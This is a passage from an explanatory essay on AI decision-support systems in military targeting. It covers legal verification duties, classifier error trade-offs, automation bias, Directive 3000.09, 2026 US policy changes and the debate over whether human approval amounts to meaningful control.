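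Wolf imagines that 99% of people who match every feature are militants, but that only half of all militants match every feature. Loosening the match finds more militants and more civilians. Suppose there are 1,000 militants. Requiring a full match finds 500 of them, along with about 5 civilians. If a looser rule finds 800 militants and is right 90% of the time, it also lists about 89 civilians. The change adds 300 militants and 84 civilians, so about 22% of the extra names are wrong, though the commander may think of it as accepting 90% accuracy instead of 99%. The officer who later reviews one name for a few minutes cannot see or change that trade-off.

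The duty to verify targets includes keeping records current. A report to the prosecutor of the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, quoted by Wolf, held that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate intelligence about potential targets. By that standard, a military has failed to verify a target if its database still lists a school as a base, even if every reviewer followed procedure on the day of the strike.

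Early checks also take less staff time per target as the pace of targeting rises. If testing a classifier takes 500 staff hours, that is 30 minutes per target over 1,000 nominations and three minutes over 10,000. A force that wants software to help it strike faster therefore has less excuse for not testing it.

The main legal difficulty is determining who owes the duty. Article 57 addresses those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, which may not include an engineer who picked a classifier's threshold two years earlier. But a commander can't retest the classifier before each strike. The most workable reading is probably that commanders must find out whether the system has been tested for the conditions in which they plan to use it and, if it hasn't, must not use it as though it had.

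Early checks can't replace a final one, because a family may have moved in since. Wolf regards the human operator as central but doubts that an operator could retrace how the software combined its data. The operator can still test plausibility by looking at some of the same data and asking whether the result seems right. The value of this test depends on the time available, training, working hours and how understandable the system is. The operator can also check information that the software has not used, which is verification in the stricter sense.

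### What a recommendation does to legal judgement

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) dispute the common view that decision-support systems are fairly harmless because a person still decides. Drawing on reports about Israeli operations since October 2023, they argue that such systems now help identify, select and nominate targets before a commander considers a strike. In their view, this can narrow or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They add that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort oversight and accountability.

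A legal question is answered at each step in the process, and the next person may treat it as closed. If a file reaches a military lawyer under the heading "Hamas operative", for example, the lawyer may assume that the person can lawfully be attacked and spend the available time on the collateral damage estimate.

Software that selects targets can also hide other options from the person reviewing them. Article 57 requires a force that can choose between targets of similar military value to attack the one likely to endanger civilians least. If software puts forward 50 of 1,000 possible targets, a lawyer can object to any of the 50 but can't tell whether attacking one of the other 950 would have endangered civilians less. The War on the Rocks article calls this a "triage trap".

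Human analysts filter targets too, and Wolf sees no inherent reason for software to produce more false targets than they do. But an analyst can explain the choice afterwards, which may be impossible with a complex model. Dorsey and Bo's case study depends on reporting that the Israeli military disputes. It is better evidence of how legal review can go wrong than of how often it does. It is also open to Shereshevsky's complaint that legal scholars assume people defer to AI without testing whether they do.

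### What the written rules ask of a reviewer

The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed services must certify that operators are trained to do so. Displays must be readily understandable to trained operators and give clear feedback on the system's status, which would have helped the crew of the USS Gettysburg when their IFF failed. The directive does not specify what evidence an operator must examine, or for how long.

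The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that identify potential targets and cue them to an operator, so it covers the recommendations that Aegis and Patriot make. A separate program that gives headquarters staff the same kind of advice, in the form of a target list, probably falls outside the directive because it is not part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the targeting software as a weapon system in its own right.

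Officials disagree about what the directive requires. In June 2026 the Pentagon told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). A former official whose office rewrote the directive calls this kind of claim a myth in War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), and worries that it makes the armed forces needlessly reluctant to use autonomy. The directive's text supports the former official, because it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human action, and lets senior officials approve such weapons. It also exempts some supervised defences against time-critical attacks from senior review, which fits the missile example, though these defences still need testing.

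Two international efforts differ in scope. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. It calls for training people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. It does not mention the opposite problem, algorithm aversion. The United Nations talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, not software that advises a person.

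| Text | What it asks for | Does it cover decision support? | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Everything feasible to verify the target | Yes, whatever the source of the target | Binding law |
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons that allow appropriate human judgement, trained operators, clear displays | Only inside a weapon system | Pentagon policy, with an update ordered in June 2026 |
| Political Declaration | Training on limits and automation bias | Yes | Not legally binding |
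| UN draft text of 2025 | Human judgement and control suited to the context | No | Draft under negotiation |
| House committee's 2027 defence bill | Guidelines for AI that recommends or influences the use of force | Yes | Proposal, June 2026 |
| HALO Act | A named commander with final authority, and records of target selection | Only with autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons | Senate bill, June 2026 |

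### American policy in 2026

Several American policies changed during 2026, mostly in favour of speed. On 9 January Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times, describes a new chapter that foresees systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. The doctrine warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

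The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days of 5 June, making it due on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, had told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating". His example, in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, was an interceptor in space that might have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of its launch. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would balance rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries manipulate such systems into causing friendly fire or civilian deaths.

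The House committee's bill would close the gap for headquarters software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the bill would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions to use force, including target development. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls that a big change. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but fears that lawmakers will be slow to loosen the limits as the technology improves.

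The Pentagon has few people to apply its existing rules. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Without monitoring, a commander can hardly learn how often a system errs in the field. The office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

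Civilian-harm staffing was also cut deeply before the Minab strike. The administration has tried to close the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* notes that Congress required the centre by law and would have to reverse that requirement.

### Does approval amount to control?

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing on military AI. The commission announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that the hearing would cover decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. The five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the armed forces. They warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio's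 *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Human Rights Watch, which sent one of the witnesses, has campaigned for more than a decade to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

They argue that an approval button proves only that someone could have stopped the strike. Control in a fuller sense requires that the person had the evidence and time to decide differently, and would probably have done so if the target was wrong.

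The Pentagon says that people make the decisions and that the law already governs them. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Hegseth told senators in the spring, "AI is not making lethal decisions." The law holds commanders responsible for a strike but sets no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI. Defenders of existing law see this as an advantage, because a duty to verify targets by every feasible means also covers tools that nobody had imagined when the duty was written in 1977. A rule could not set one review time for every case, because the time needed to check a building would be too long for responding to an incoming missile.

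They can also argue that waiting gets people killed. Suppose a rocket launcher is killing one person every two hours, with the same 5% doubt and 40 civilians as in the depot example. On average, two people would die during the four-hour wait for the same image, and the image would save 1.2. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues more broadly that targeting procedures built for counter-insurgency are unlikely to suit a war with China. But the argument against waiting is weak for a building that has stood in the same place for ten years, and many targets on the first day of a war are like that.

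The two sides disagree more about how to tell whether an officer has fulfilled the duty than about the duty itself. Making a commander responsible lets a court assign blame, but does little to reveal poor checks before people die. The HALO Act would help because it would require the Pentagon to keep records of how its people chose targets and made decisions, as MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes.

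The War on the Rocks article proposes that reviewers use AI too, as a "live red team" that challenges each target nomination on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. Nobody has published a test of this in real targeting. The AI would need information from outside the target's file to catch an outdated record like the one at Minab.
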